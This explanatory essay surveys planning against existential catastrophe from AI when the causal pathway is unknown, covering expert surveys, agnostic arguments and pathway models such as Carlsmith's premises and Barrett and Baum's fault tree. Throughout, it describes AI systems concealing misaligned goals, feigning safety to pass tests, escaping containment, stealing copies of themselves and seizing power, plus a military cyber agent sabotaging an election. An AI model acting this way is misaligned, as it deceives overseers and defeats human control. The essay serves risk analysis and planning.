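# Planning against AI catastrophe when the pathway is unknown

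## The choice between one pathway and many

Planning against AI catastrophe means choosing measures that make artificial intelligence (AI) less likely to destroy humanity or ruin its future. Governments, AI companies and research funders all do some of this work, with limited money and staff. Researchers have proposed several quite different routes to such a catastrophe. A powerful system might escape its developers' control, a terrorist might use one to design a pathogen, or two states might go to war over who builds one first. Experts disagree about which route is most likely.

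The choice matters because a measure that blocks one pathway may do nothing against another. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out that misuse can begin with a system that works as intended, so a technique that makes AI faithful to its user's wishes does not stop a malicious user. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that such techniques are also not enough to prevent a slow loss of human influence over the economy and the state.

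The international risk management standard ISO 31000 advises managers to rank risks by impact weighted by likelihood, and to allocate effort in proportion to expected harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports expert estimates of the likelihood and severity of 24 AI risks over five years. It used the Delphi method, in which 272 experts gave anonymous ratings over three rounds and could revise their answers after reading one another's reasons. Dangerous capabilities in AI systems and competition between developers or states tied for the highest mean severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The panel's mean probability of catastrophic harm was 21.5% for the former and 16.6% for the latter, with overlapping confidence intervals, and 18 of the 24 risks reached at least 10% if organisations and governments took no new measures. These figures give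 a planner little reason to plan for only one risk. However, "catastrophic" in the study could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, which is far less severe than the end of humanity, and the ranking might change at that higher threshold.

### Terms

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Sienicki and Sienicki separate three endpoints: extinction, an irreversible collapse that leaves survivors unable to restore a viable civilisation, and permanent disempowerment, in which people may live comfortably but have no realistic way of regaining influence over the course of events. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI strategy, also counts dystopia. Because the loss must be permanent, a pandemic that killed a billion people would not qualify if the survivors could recover. Convergence Analysis notes that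 lesser disasters still matter to planners, because they can weaken a society's response to later threats or serve as a warning that improves it.

A pathway is a causal route from the development or use of AI to an existential catastrophe. A pathway model explicitly describes one pathway as a chain or tree of steps, with or without probabilities. Many authors say "threat model" instead. *Threat Models (AI)*, a reference page on LessWrong, a forum for AI safety discussion, defines a threat model as a story of how a particular risk plays out. The page credits the researcher Rohin Shah with a stricter definition, in which the model must explain both how artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of task) comes about and how it then leads to catastrophe.

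A model of this kind can be simple. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) contains a flowchart in which capable AI comes into wide use, displaces people from paid work, and leaves them unable to afford what they need to survive. Drawing the steps shows where a planner could intervene and what remains unproven. In this case, much of what a planner could do comes later in the chain, in how society absorbs AI and meets people's needs. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that every step needs its own argument, because evidence that AI can cause severe harm does not establish that the harm would spread, that attempts to stop it would fail, or that nobody could recover afterwards.

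Deep uncertainty exists when the parties to a decision do not know, or do not agree on, the right model or the probabilities. A roulette player faces a milder uncertainty, because she knows the odds but not where the ball will land. The DMDU Society, an association of specialists in such decisions, also includes in its definition disagreement over which consequences to consider and how much each one matters. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American policy research organisation RAND, defines the term in much the same way.

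AI catastrophe meets all of these criteria. Some researchers model a sudden seizure of control and others a slow erosion of it. On probabilities, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a 2023 survey that asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The 1,321 who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, which indicates that a minority gave much higher estimates. The audience at the Harvard event that the paper studies gave a mean of 50.5% beforehand, though people who attend a talk on AI risk are not a random sample. On values, Saeri and colleagues had to place different harms on one scale, and they acknowledge that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to the one million they matched it with.

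### Five pathways in outline

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) contrasts newer, gradual scenarios with the conventional accounts, in which misaligned AI takes over. In the conventional accounts, an AI system acquires goals its developers did not intend, may conceal this for a time, and then gains enough resources or authority that nobody can stop it. The system need not be hostile, because continued operation and extra resources can help it towards many different goals, though Sienicki and Sienicki add that a capable system need not seek power at all.

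In misuse, people deliberately use AI to cause harm, such as by developing a more dangerous pathogen or more effective malware, and the system does as they ask. Convergence Analysis doubts that even a massive cyber attack would directly threaten humanity's future, so an existential catastrophe from misuse would probably involve a biological attack, or a cyber attack that sets off something worse.

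People can lose influence gradually, without a plot or a sudden jump in AI capability. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people largely because they depend on people's work and participation. As machines replace that work, the dependence weakens. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens, and companies that gain from replacing people can use their wealth to shape politics and opinion, until people can no longer change course.

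A small group could use AI to seize power over everyone else. Such groups have always needed soldiers and officials, who might refuse orders, but obedient AI systems would remove that obstacle. This would be an existential catastrophe only if the group could hold power permanently and used it to close off most of what humanity might have become.

Competition over AI could also lead to war if a state attacked to keep a rival from gaining a decisive lead or to protect its own. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examine three scenarios and judge the probability of such a war to be low, though they think an attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI is more likely than an attack to prevent a monopoly. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, sees a significant risk of pre-emptive war, mainly because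 rivals would find it hard to make promises that bind them later. These views may differ less than they seem to, since even a low probability can be significant when the stakes are this high. Either way, a further argument would be needed to show that the war left no route to recovery.

The five pathways overlap. A race between states can push developers to release unsafe systems, which makes takeover more likely, and conspirators who give an AI system command of an army also give it a chance to take over if it is misaligned. Saeri and colleagues found a similar overlap in their survey, where AI help with a bioweapon plausibly belonged under two headings. These overlaps make it harder to assign each pathway its own probability, but they also help planners, because one measure at a shared step can act on several pathways.

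### Which pathway, how likely, and what to do

A planner can be agnostic about how AI would cause a catastrophe, about whether a catastrophe is likely, or about what to do. Existing work shows that a planner can be agnostic about one of these without being agnostic about the others, though people often assume that anyone unsure of the pathway must also doubt that a catastrophe will happen, or must have nothing to recommend.

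Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, leave the pathway partly open. They study loss of control, meaning situations in which people can no longer direct or stop an AI system, but they exclude gradual disempowerment. They decline to estimate the likelihood of particular scenarios, and say the trigger could be misalignment or a plain malfunction. They consider it highly likely that society will encounter a loss-of-control threat at some point. They recommend examining where an organisation deploys a system, limiting the tools and resources within its reach, and granting it only the permissions its task requires.

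Planners can act before deciding how far AI is likely to advance. RAND's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) urges national security leaders to be ready to adapt their strategic plans, whether they are bullish or bearish about AI's prospects, and to identify practical steps they can take now. This advice depends on preparation using few enough resources to be justified even if the worst never comes.

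Kulveit and colleagues describe their pathway in detail and regard the risk as substantial, but they say that no one has "a concrete plausible plan" for stopping it. They offer some proposals for slowing or averting the process but do not claim that these add up to a solution. A detailed model of a pathway therefore does not guarantee a targeted measure against it, which weakens one of the main reasons to commit to a single pathway.

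Some researchers object to estimating the likelihood of catastrophe without specifying a pathway. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the 2023 survey and later regretted it. He objects in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey promotes speculation about extinction "without specifying by which mechanism" it would happen, and that such talk draws attention away from more urgent harms. Katja Grace, who led the survey, replies that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern. Her reply justifies asking the question, but it does not show that the answers are accurate. Convergence Analysis quotes a warning from the survey's own report that these experts are not accurate forecasters across the range of the survey's questions.

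Van Erven's objection is nonetheless more limited than it seems. A doctor can be confident that a frail patient will fall ill this winter without knowing which illness it will be, and the probability that some pathway leads to catastrophe is at least as high as the probability that any particular one does. But the doctor has seen many frail patients, and no comparable record exists for advanced AI. An estimate that doesn't specify a pathway therefore has to rest on general arguments about powerful technology, or on adding up the probabilities of pathways that someone has examined.

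### From single-pathway to scenario-agnostic planning

Single-pathway planning means choosing measures assuming that one named pathway is the one that matters. Scenario-agnostic planning means choosing measures for how they perform across many pathways, including ones that nobody has listed. This second approach has no settled name. Emergency planners call a policy "all-hazards" when the same arrangements serve for a flood, a fire or an epidemic. "Threat-agnostic" usually describes a particular measure that works before anyone has identified the danger, such as air filtration against an unknown germ. "Robust" comes from decision analysis. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) uses it for planning that does not start from a single best estimate of the future.

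An analyst can call a strategy robust only over the futures she has thought to test, whereas an all-hazards arrangement should also help against dangers she did not think of. The term "robust agent-agnostic processes", coined by the researcher Andrew Critch, sounds related but refers to a type of failure that unfolds more or less regardless of which people or systems take part.

Simple arithmetic shows what divides the two kinds of planning. Let *P* be the total risk and *p* the part of it that runs through one pathway. A targeted measure, one that acts on that pathway alone, removes a fraction *t* of *p*. A broad measure at the same cost removes a smaller fraction *b* of the risk from every pathway. The targeted measure then prevents more when *tp* is greater than *bP*, which is to say when

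*p* / *P* > *b* / *t*.

Suppose that the targeted measure removes 20% of the risk from its pathway and the broad one removes 5% of the risk from every pathway. The targeted measure reduces total risk more only if its pathway holds over a quarter of the total. With five equal pathways and no others, the broad measure would be slightly better, cutting total risk by 5% rather than 4%. These figures are invented, and the calculation overstates the benefit of both measures because a society that escapes one catastrophe remains exposed to the others. Even so, the choice depends on how concentrated the risk is and how much effectiveness a measure loses when it has to work on every pathway, and both are disputed. Unlisted pathways affect *P*, so a planner who ignores them will overrate the targeted measure.

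Few actual plans sit at either end. Kulveit and colleagues report that misuse and abrupt takeover have motivated most of the work on existential risk from AI. Convergence Analysis describes an early version of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the AI company Anthropic's rules for managing the risks of its models, as designed for only two dangers: misuse, and systems that act and copy themselves autonomously. Planning for only two pathways is close to single-pathway planning.

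Frelinger and Mueller (2026) are nearer the agnostic end. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, they propose making the AI ecosystem more resilient so that the United States could come through the transition to AGI without an all-out race, though they still have a specific danger in mind, conflict between states. Jackson (2026) takes a broader view in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, treating resilience and risk management as core elements of national AI strategy.

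A plan can also combine the two approaches. A funder might put half its money into the pathway it thinks most likely and the rest into measures that would help with several. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, which Convergence Analysis discusses, describes a plan that hedges over how technically difficult it is to make AI safe, rather than over pathways. The company works on both better safety techniques and better ways of detecting whether a system is safe. The techniques would help developers build beneficial systems if the problem proves easy. If it proves impossible to solve, the detection work would provide evidence to convince everyone else. Such a plan can allow for uncertainty about how hard alignment is while still largely assuming that misalignment is the danger.

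Convergence Analysis observes that an ideal strategy would work in every scenario, but that most strategies will probably work in some and fail in others. The planner then has to judge which group of scenarios is more likely, so she still needs some of the probabilities she had hoped to do without.

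## Deciding whether to act before the pathway is known

A planner who doesn't know which pathway matters still has to decide whether to act. If a sound case for concern had to name a pathway, she would need to wait until researchers agreed on one. Several writers have tried to make a case without naming any. Alex Flint, an independent AI researcher, argues from the history of human power, and the blogger Lovre argues from the difficulty of steering rapid change. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, argue that people can foresee the outcome without foreseeing how it will happen. Flint and Lovre reach modest conclusions from fairly few assumptions about AI systems themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares are confident that everyone would die, a conclusion that requires much stronger assumptions.

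### Rapid gains in human power

In *AI Risk for Epistemic Minimalists* (2021), Flint asks how little someone has to believe in order to worry about AI. His argument is roughly as follows.

1. Every system that now has power over the future of life on Earth, such as a government or a court system, needs people to run it. AI may soon give us powerful systems that do not.
2. People usually deploy powerful systems once they can make them, and they gradually improve anything they can tinker with. They cannot tinker with human minds, but they could tinker with every part of an AI system.
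3. Human power will therefore grow quickly, over years or decades.
4. Quick increases in human power have tended to raise existential risk.
5. So AI will, by default, raise existential risk.

Google's search engine can answer a query without human help, but it would soon stop working without the people who maintain its software, data centres and power supply. The Curiosity rover can do a few things by itself on Mars, but it affects the future only through the people who use its data. Flint thinks AI could remove this dependence in several ways, including goal-directed systems, the gradual automation of factories and bureaucracies, and computer emulations of human minds. People might hold their new power for minutes, for decades or for good, but in each case there would be a period in which they gained it quickly, so Flint does not need to decide whether they eventually lose control.

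The historical premise is the weakest. To avoid a circular argument, Flint leaves AI out of the record and points to a ten-thousand-year trend in which power and existential risk have risen together. But nobody has ever observed an existential catastrophe, so the trend is not based on a count of them. People believe the risk has risen because they have some idea of how a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could destroy civilisation. Flint names no pathway for AI, but he relies on pathways that others have worked out for older technologies. Power also lowers some risks, since a society that can track asteroids is more likely to survive one, and Flint accepts that some rapid gains in power have made people safer. The trend may indicate the direction in which AI would push the risk, but not how far.

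Concern would not justify new work if humanity already had the problem under control. Flint doubts that it does, because companies in 2021 seemed to be deploying machine learning at whatever pace ordinary economic incentives produced. If governments and companies had coordinated on the wisest pace, it would probably have differed from the market's. A planner would need to recheck this premise whenever a developer or government holds a system back. Even then, Flint notes, the delay might reflect haphazard regulation on top of haphazard development rather than a wise choice of pace.

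Flint says he does not have much to offer on what to do. He argues that claiming nothing can help would be very bold, since it means ruling out every possible course of action, and nobody understands AI development well enough to do that. This is a good reason to expect that some useful measure exists, but it doesn't help a planner find it.

### Rapid change that is hard to steer

Lovre's argument, in *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger*, is shorter.

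1. AI is likely to change every aspect of life on Earth very quickly, and by more than anything since our species began.
2. Rapid and dramatic change is hard to steer precisely, especially when the technology is new and the powerful parties involved want different things.
3. So it is possible that the change will go very badly for people.

Lovre claims only that this is possible, and finds debate over the exact probability of doom distracting. Anyone who accepts the premises should probably accept the conclusion, but the conclusion is weak. Nobody steered industrialisation precisely either, and it left most people richer and longer-lived. To show that a bad outcome is likely, Lovre would also have to show that most of the possible outcomes of an unsteered change are bad. The first premise is also demanding, since someone who expects AI to matter about as much as electricity did would reject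 it.

Lovre uses the phrase "deep agnosticism" for accepting this argument while taking no view on any particular source of risk. Lovre thinks someone in that position should mostly want a society that can respond sensibly to events nobody predicted, which applies to governments and the executives of AI companies as much as to public debate. Lovre also wants people to understand the technology as deeply as they can, and wants peace and the rule of law. Lovre further suggests that AI systems should be able to make mutually beneficial trades with people and, more speculatively, that humanity might need many AI systems wiser than current humans to help it through the transition.

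These last two suggestions assume more about the source of the risk than the others do. Trade is a sensible policy if AI systems gain more from dealing with people than from overpowering them. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), an introduction to the extinction threat written mainly by Rob Bensinger, denies that they would, and points out that people did not keep trading with horses after the car arrived. Filling the world with capable AI systems could help if those systems are trustworthy, but make matters worse if they are not. A planner with no view about the source of the risk could support better institutions, but would have trouble supporting either of these proposals.

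### A predictable outcome by an unpredictable route

Yudkowsky set out the idea behind his and Soares's claim in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). Suppose a friend drives you to the airport through a city you do not know. You cannot predict which way she will turn at each junction, but you can predict that you will arrive, because you know that she wants to get you there, knows the city, and plans well enough to manage it. Similarly, a poor chess player cannot predict the moves of former world champion Garry Kasparov, but can predict that he will beat a weaker grandmaster.

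Yudkowsky and Soares apply this to AI in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and its online supplement. In the supplement page *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, they say they cannot predict the moves of the chess program Stockfish, but can easily predict that it would beat them. They expect that as AI systems become smarter, the systems' actions will become harder to predict, but their success in reaching whatever they are steering towards will become easier to predict. In an interview with the Carnegie Endowment, Soares also said it was much easier to predict that AI would eventually cross a critical threshold than to say when.

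The chess example does not get to human extinction without further premises, which MIRI supplies.

1. Developers will build superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses people in every capacity.
2. It will pursue long-term goals persistently and change its plans when something gets in the way.
3. Its goals will not be the ones its developers intended.
4. More resources and more control help with almost any goal, so the system will have reason to take what people need to live, or to remove them as possible rivals.
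5. It will be able to do so.
6. So humanity will die out, by one route or another.

MIRI's research leadership puts the probability of extinction at more than 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. MIRI accepts that nobody can predict the specifics, but denies that this makes good and bad outcomes equally likely. A lottery ticket will either win or lose, but the chance of winning is not 50%. MIRI thinks a good outcome is similarly unlikely, because most of the goals a superintelligence might have would be bad for humanity.

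This argument leaves much less open than Flint's. It takes misaligned AI as the cause and in effect leaves open only the last steps, such as whether people die from a pathogen, from machines that overheat the planet, or from something nobody has thought of. It therefore offers little to someone mainly worried about a war between states or a human dictatorship.

Leaving those steps blank makes some of the premises more plausible, but not all of them. MIRI argues that a superintelligence could prepare many takeover attempts at once and would need only one to work. Ten independent attempts with a 20% chance each would give it an 89% chance of succeeding at least once, although real attempts would not be independent, because people who discovered one might shut the system down, stopping the rest. This supports the fifth premise but not the premises about goals, and the argument needs all five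 to be true. If each had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the probability that all five are true would be about 59%. To raise that to 90%, each premise would need a probability of about 98%. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has modeled AI takeover by estimating the probabilities of premises of this kind and multiplying them.

In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review of the book for the legal publication Lawfare, Jakub Kraus (2025) doubts that the premises deserve that much confidence. He accepts that misalignment is a serious possibility but argues that nobody yet knows how hard it will be to prevent. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI system to natural selection, which favoured reproduction but produced people who crave ice cream. Kraus replies that evolution had no engineer who could pause it, test the results and make changes. He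 also thinks earlier AI systems might help researchers align later ones. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a system able to solve the problem by itself would already be too dangerous to trust. The disagreement depends on whether a system can help with this research before it becomes dangerous, which the chess analogy cannot settle.

### When the chess analogy holds

Yudkowsky says in *Belief in Intelligence* that he can predict the result of Kasparov's game because he knows Kasparov's goals, at least within the confines of the board. Nobody would know the goals of a misaligned superintelligence, so even if we predict that it will achieve them, we can't infer from this alone whether people will survive. MIRI makes that inference using its premise about resources and control. If the premise is false, a superintelligence could be as unbeatable as Stockfish and still leave people alive.

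Chess also has fixed rules and a fixed definition of a win, and one player can win only if the other loses. Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, calls the world "a larger chess board" in a passage that MIRI quotes, but the world has no agreed end point. An AI system might "win" by controlling more resources than people do, or by killing them, and these outcomes are very different for people. There may also be more than two sides. Kraus expects that billions of capable AI agents could exist by the time a superintelligence appears, and that some might help people resist it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people would not know how to keep those agents on their side. This may be true, but it is a separate claim about alignment that does not follow from the chess analogy.

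Chess players also start with equal forces. *When do brains beat brawn in chess?* describes an experiment in which an amateur took pieces away from Stockfish to see how large a handicap would offset its skill. He concluded that intelligence would not obviously beat material advantage, since a rogue AI system caught early might face the world's armies while still depending on people for electricity. Readers objected that Stockfish plays as though its opponent were perfect, so it does not set the traps that would catch a weak player. One reported that the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura gave away his queen in every one of a series of fast online games and still reached a rating typical of many chess masters. A handicap that defeats Stockfish might therefore not defeat an opponent that knows how people make mistakes. Another reader thought the exercise pointless, because we can learn almost nothing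 from the handicap that matters in chess about the one that would matter in a real conflict. This objection seems right, and it applies just as much to using an even game of chess to show that a superintelligence would win.

How much intelligence helps also depends on the game. A child can learn to draw every game of noughts and crosses against any opponent, however clever. MIRI argues that real life is at the other extreme, with so many more options than chess that defenders could anticipate a hundred kinds of attack and still have most of them left to consider. A commenter on the chess experiment took the opposite view, arguing that because the world is so hard to predict, greater intelligence may help only on average and over a long time, which makes it less decisive in a single contest. A far better meteorologist still cannot say what the weather will be on a given day next year. *To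 what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, combines the two views. Its author would bet heavily on the chess program AlphaZero against all the world's grandmasters working together, but still concludes that "superintelligence is not omnipotence".

Finally, we trust Kasparov to win because he has beaten so many other players, and if he lost, we would learn that we had overrated him. A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* compared him to a thermostat, which keeps a room at 20°C although nobody can say when the heating will come on. We trust the thermostat because we know how it works. No superintelligence has competed against humanity, and MIRI itself stresses that people could test a theory of how to align one only once in the conditions that matter. Evidence for the prediction therefore has to come from earlier steps,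 such as whether today's systems acquire unintended goals or resist correction, and someone has to describe those steps before anyone can look for them.

### Whether an argument without a mechanism can guide action

Dubber and Lazar (2025) object in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that much writing on loss of control shows that catastrophe is conceivable without telling anyone what to do about it. They have in mind Yudkowsky's earlier work, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's work, and the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. In their view, these accounts invite readers to conclude that, unless AI advances very abruptly, "we could afford to wait" for clearer evidence. A planner who knows only that an AI system would win somehow cannot tell whether to protect laboratories, food supplies or missile systems.

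Dubber and Lazar propose a mechanism in which a state builds an autonomous AI agent for cyber warfare and loses control of it. They go through the seven stages of a cyber attack and argue that AI tools could already perform nearly all of them in 2025, though the tools were weakest at making independent decisions about the final objective. In one example, a state tells the agent to disrupt an election. The agent breaks into the electoral commission's network, learns from stolen documents that the commission prints its voter rolls a week before polling day, and wipes the servers and backups eight days before polling day. This level of detail points to a specific defence, printing the rolls earlier, that planners could not derive from an argument based on the history of human power.

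However, the example is far less severe than an existential catastrophe. Dubber and Lazar's definition of catastrophe starts at around the scale of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, and mechanisms for smaller disasters are generally easier to describe because more of the steps resemble past events. Their recommendations also extend beyond their pathway. They want states to keep these agents from rogue actors and develop ways of disabling them, but they also want more resilient infrastructure with manual backups, which would help against human hackers too. Their specific model helped show where to apply a general measure.

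People asked for a mechanism usually reply that any concrete story is almost certainly wrong. Each added detail makes the story less likely to come true, and a reader with the right expertise will usually find a mistake. Arguments then tend to end where they began. For example, a sceptic asks how exactly AI would kill everyone, someone suggests tiny self-replicating machines, the sceptic explains why these are implausible, and the other person says that the machines were never the point. Lovre adds that overly specific arguments can do harm, because people may give less scrutiny to the real danger if it doesn't match them.

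This is a good reason not to treat a story as a forecast, but stories can still be useful. Even if the election example is wrong about the servers, the country and the date, it is still worth asking what an attacker could learn from an organisation's own schedule. The important question is whether the same defence works across many versions of the story. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves spend three chapters of their book on a fictional system called Sable, which steals a copy of itself and starts a pandemic. Kraus uses the story against them, pointing out that better security at AI companies and biological laboratories would have made both steps harder.

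The charge that vague arguments justify waiting is less convincing. Let *q* be the probability of catastrophe and *L* the loss it would bring. Let *s* be the share of that expected loss which preparation could prevent if it began now but could not prevent if it began after clear warning signs. Preparing now is worth a cost *c* when

*qsL* > *c*.

Lovre argues in effect that *q* is greater than zero, Flint that AI will push it up, and Kraus that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high. But a bare possibility is not enough to justify preparing, even though *L* is enormous, because the same reasoning would apply to every catastrophe that anyone can imagine. The decision also depends on *s*. If warning signs come early and people can respond in time, *s* is close to zero and waiting does little harm. MIRI thinks that waiting is probably not survivable, because AI is advancing quickly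 and nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. Dubber and Lazar think preparation should start now because states have strong incentives to field these agents before fully testing them. Both arguments against waiting depend on how much warning people will get, so they rest partly on claims about pathways.

### What a planner can do with such an argument

Flint's argument seems strong enough to justify giving AI attention and funding people to study it. Research is relatively cheap, and much of its value lies in finding out whether *q* and *s* are large. The argument also supports general preparation that is inexpensive or worth having anyway, such as governments that can respond competently to a surprise. Large, expensive measures need more justification. If its premises hold, MIRI's argument can support one such measure, halting development, even though MIRI admits that it cannot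 say how people would die. This is because every route MIRI considers begins with someone building a superintelligence. But MIRI's confidence in the proposal rests on its premises about goals and power, so a planner who doubts those premises has no basis for the same confidence.

None of these arguments is enough to rank specific measures against pathways as different as misuse and takeover. Suppose a funder can afford either to improve security at laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens or to develop tests for hidden goals in AI systems, but not both. Flint's argument supports both measures, since either could make a rapid gain in power safer, and Lovre's also supports both. The funder can't work out each pathway's share of the risk from the history of human power or the difficulty of steering change, so to choose between the measures she has to start examining the pathways one at a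 time.

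## Modelling one pathway step by step

A pathway model lets a planner judge each step towards a catastrophe separately. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) built one for takeover by misaligned AI while working at Open Philanthropy, a funder of research on AI risk. He asked how likely such a catastrophe was by 2070, a date he chose because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right.

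### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith focuses on AI systems he calls APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. They outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out, and they understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from having power over people. He worries that an APS system with faulty objectives would try to gain power and keep it.

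The table gives his premises and the probability he put on each in April 2021. Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true, so multiplying the six probabilities gives the probability that all the premises are true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Developers are able to build APS systems, at a cost they can afford | 65% | 65% |
| 2. They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
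| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause great damage, say more than $1 trillion in total | 65% | 14% |
| 5. The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

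Carlsmith's estimate was therefore about 5%. In May 2022 he added a note to the report saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10%, but he did not give new figures for the separate premises.

The third premise compares the difficulty of building a safe APS system with the difficulty of building an unsafe one that developers would still want to deploy. Even if safe systems were very hard to build, there might be no disaster if developers could see that their systems were unsafe and chose not to deploy them. Carlsmith expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems, and expected regulation, liability and fear of a backlash to discourage developers from deploying unsafe systems. A system could pass the tests by pretending to be safe, but he thought this was a fairly specific behaviour that developers would probably be looking for. He also thought that training might remove much of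 the tendency to seek power if developers selected strongly against it whenever they saw it. He therefore gave the premise a probability of only 40%, although he expected it to be very difficult to build a useful system that would never seek power under any circumstances.

The fourth and fifth premises depend on how people respond. The fourth involves a trillion dollars of damage, about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, and Carlsmith expected smaller failures to come first and give people a chance to act. But he thought less careful developers would put pressure on the rest. The fifth involves a complete loss of human power, which is far worse, and governments might still ban the systems responsible before that happened. Even so, he thought a world that had let the damage reach a trillion dollars would be in serious trouble.

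He gave less space to the other premises. He had doubts about incentives mainly because developers might be able to do the same work with collections of specialised systems that don't plan. He had not thought much about the sixth premise, which someone might reject if they expected the AI systems in charge to create a good future.

Carlsmith asked readers to treat all of these numbers as tentative. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His best guess moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

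### How far one premise moves the total

If a reader accepts all of Carlsmith's figures but raises the third from 40% to 80%, the total doubles to about 10%. Lowering the third to 10% instead cuts the total to 1.3%. Someone who is sure that developers will be able to build APS systems before 2070 can replace the first figure with 100%, which gives 7.9%. Moving the sixth premise from 95% to certainty adds only about a quarter of a percentage point, but a reader who thinks there is an even chance that a future run by AI would turn out well would get a total of 2.7%. The lower a premise's original figure, the more the total can grow when a reader raises it, and raising a 40% premise to certainty would multiply the total by two and a half.

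Small changes to the probabilities of several premises can affect the total as much as a large change to one. Raising each of the first five by 15% of its value, so that 40% becomes 46% and 65% becomes about 75%, also doubles the total. Carlsmith's later figure could reflect one large revision or several small ones. A planner would want to know which, because a higher figure for the third premise strengthens the case for research on building safe systems, while a higher figure for the first mostly means less time for that research.

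### Fault trees

Carlsmith's premises form a single line. To follow several lines at once, engineers use a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back through its possible causes. They have used fault trees to study nuclear power plant safety, for example. The analyst writes the failure at the top, the events or conditions that could produce it beneath, then the causes of those, and so on down. A gate joins each event to its causes. With an AND gate, the event happens only if all of its causes are present, and with an OR gate, any one of them is enough. If an event has two independent causes, each with a 50% chance, the event has a 25% chance with an AND gate and a 75% chance with an OR gate.

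*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a fault tree in which an initial AI system, called a seed AI, becomes superintelligent by repeatedly improving itself, gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world, and then causes a global catastrophe. In the tree, the catastrophe happens only if six conditions all hold.

1. An AI system can reach superintelligence by improving itself.
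2. People create a seed AI.
3. Containment fails, so the resulting superintelligence gains its advantage.
4. People fail to give it safe goals.
5. It does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on them.

Further down, OR gates show alternatives. For example, developers could create a seed AI to a new design or by copying a human brain in software. Copying a brain would require scanning it, converting the scan into digital form and running the result, so these steps sit under an AND gate. Several branches also have an "other" box for methods that Barrett and Baum had not identified.

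They then add boxes for safety measures, with arrows to the events each measure could affect. A board that reviews risky research might be able to stop a large project to build AI partly modelled on the brain, but would probably have more trouble with a seed AI that emerged from networks already in use. Showing the branches in one diagram also reveals trade-offs. If developers create a seed AI early, on slower hardware, it may improve slowly enough for people to contain it, but researchers will have had less time to learn how to give it safe goals.

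Barrett and Baum put no probabilities on the tree, because they thought rigorous estimates would need much more research. In places they also did not know whether to draw an AND gate or an OR gate. For example, they list four kinds of safety measure that developers could build into a seed AI, including safe goals and some way of keeping its goals stable as it improves. The developers fail only if all four measures fail (an AND gate) when one success is enough, but they fail if any measure fails (an OR gate) when all four are necessary. If each measure independently has a 50% chance of failing, the developers' chance of failure is 6% with the AND gate and 94% with the OR gate. More accurate estimates for the separate measures would not help much while the gate remained unknown. Barrett and Baum label these gates "AND/OR?" and suggest assigning a probability to each possibility.

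They are also inconsistent about containment. They first write that it fails if limits on self-improvement fail *or* if the superintelligence escapes its restrictions, then restate this so that both must happen. The restatement fits their definition better, since success at either stage would stop the system from gaining its advantage. A reader might miss the difference in an ordinary essay, but anyone who put numbers on the tree would have to choose between the two versions.

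### From hazard to harm in a biological attack

In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Ze Shen Chin models six risks using terms from safety engineering. A hazard is a potential source of harm, an event releases the hazard, and the consequence is the resulting harm. Chin's example for weapons of mass destruction is a biological attack.

1. A developer builds a biological design tool, an AI system that helps scientists design things such as proteins, and makes it available.
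2. A malicious actor uses the tool to help design a dangerous biological agent.
3. The attacker produces the agent.
4. The attacker releases it.
5. Many people fall ill or die.

The design tool is the hazard, because its abilities serve both medical research and weapons development. The release of the agent is the event. A planner could limit what the tool can do early in the chain, or make a pandemic less likely or less severe later on. Chin also recommends measures against deliberate misuse of any kind, such as checking who a company's customers are.

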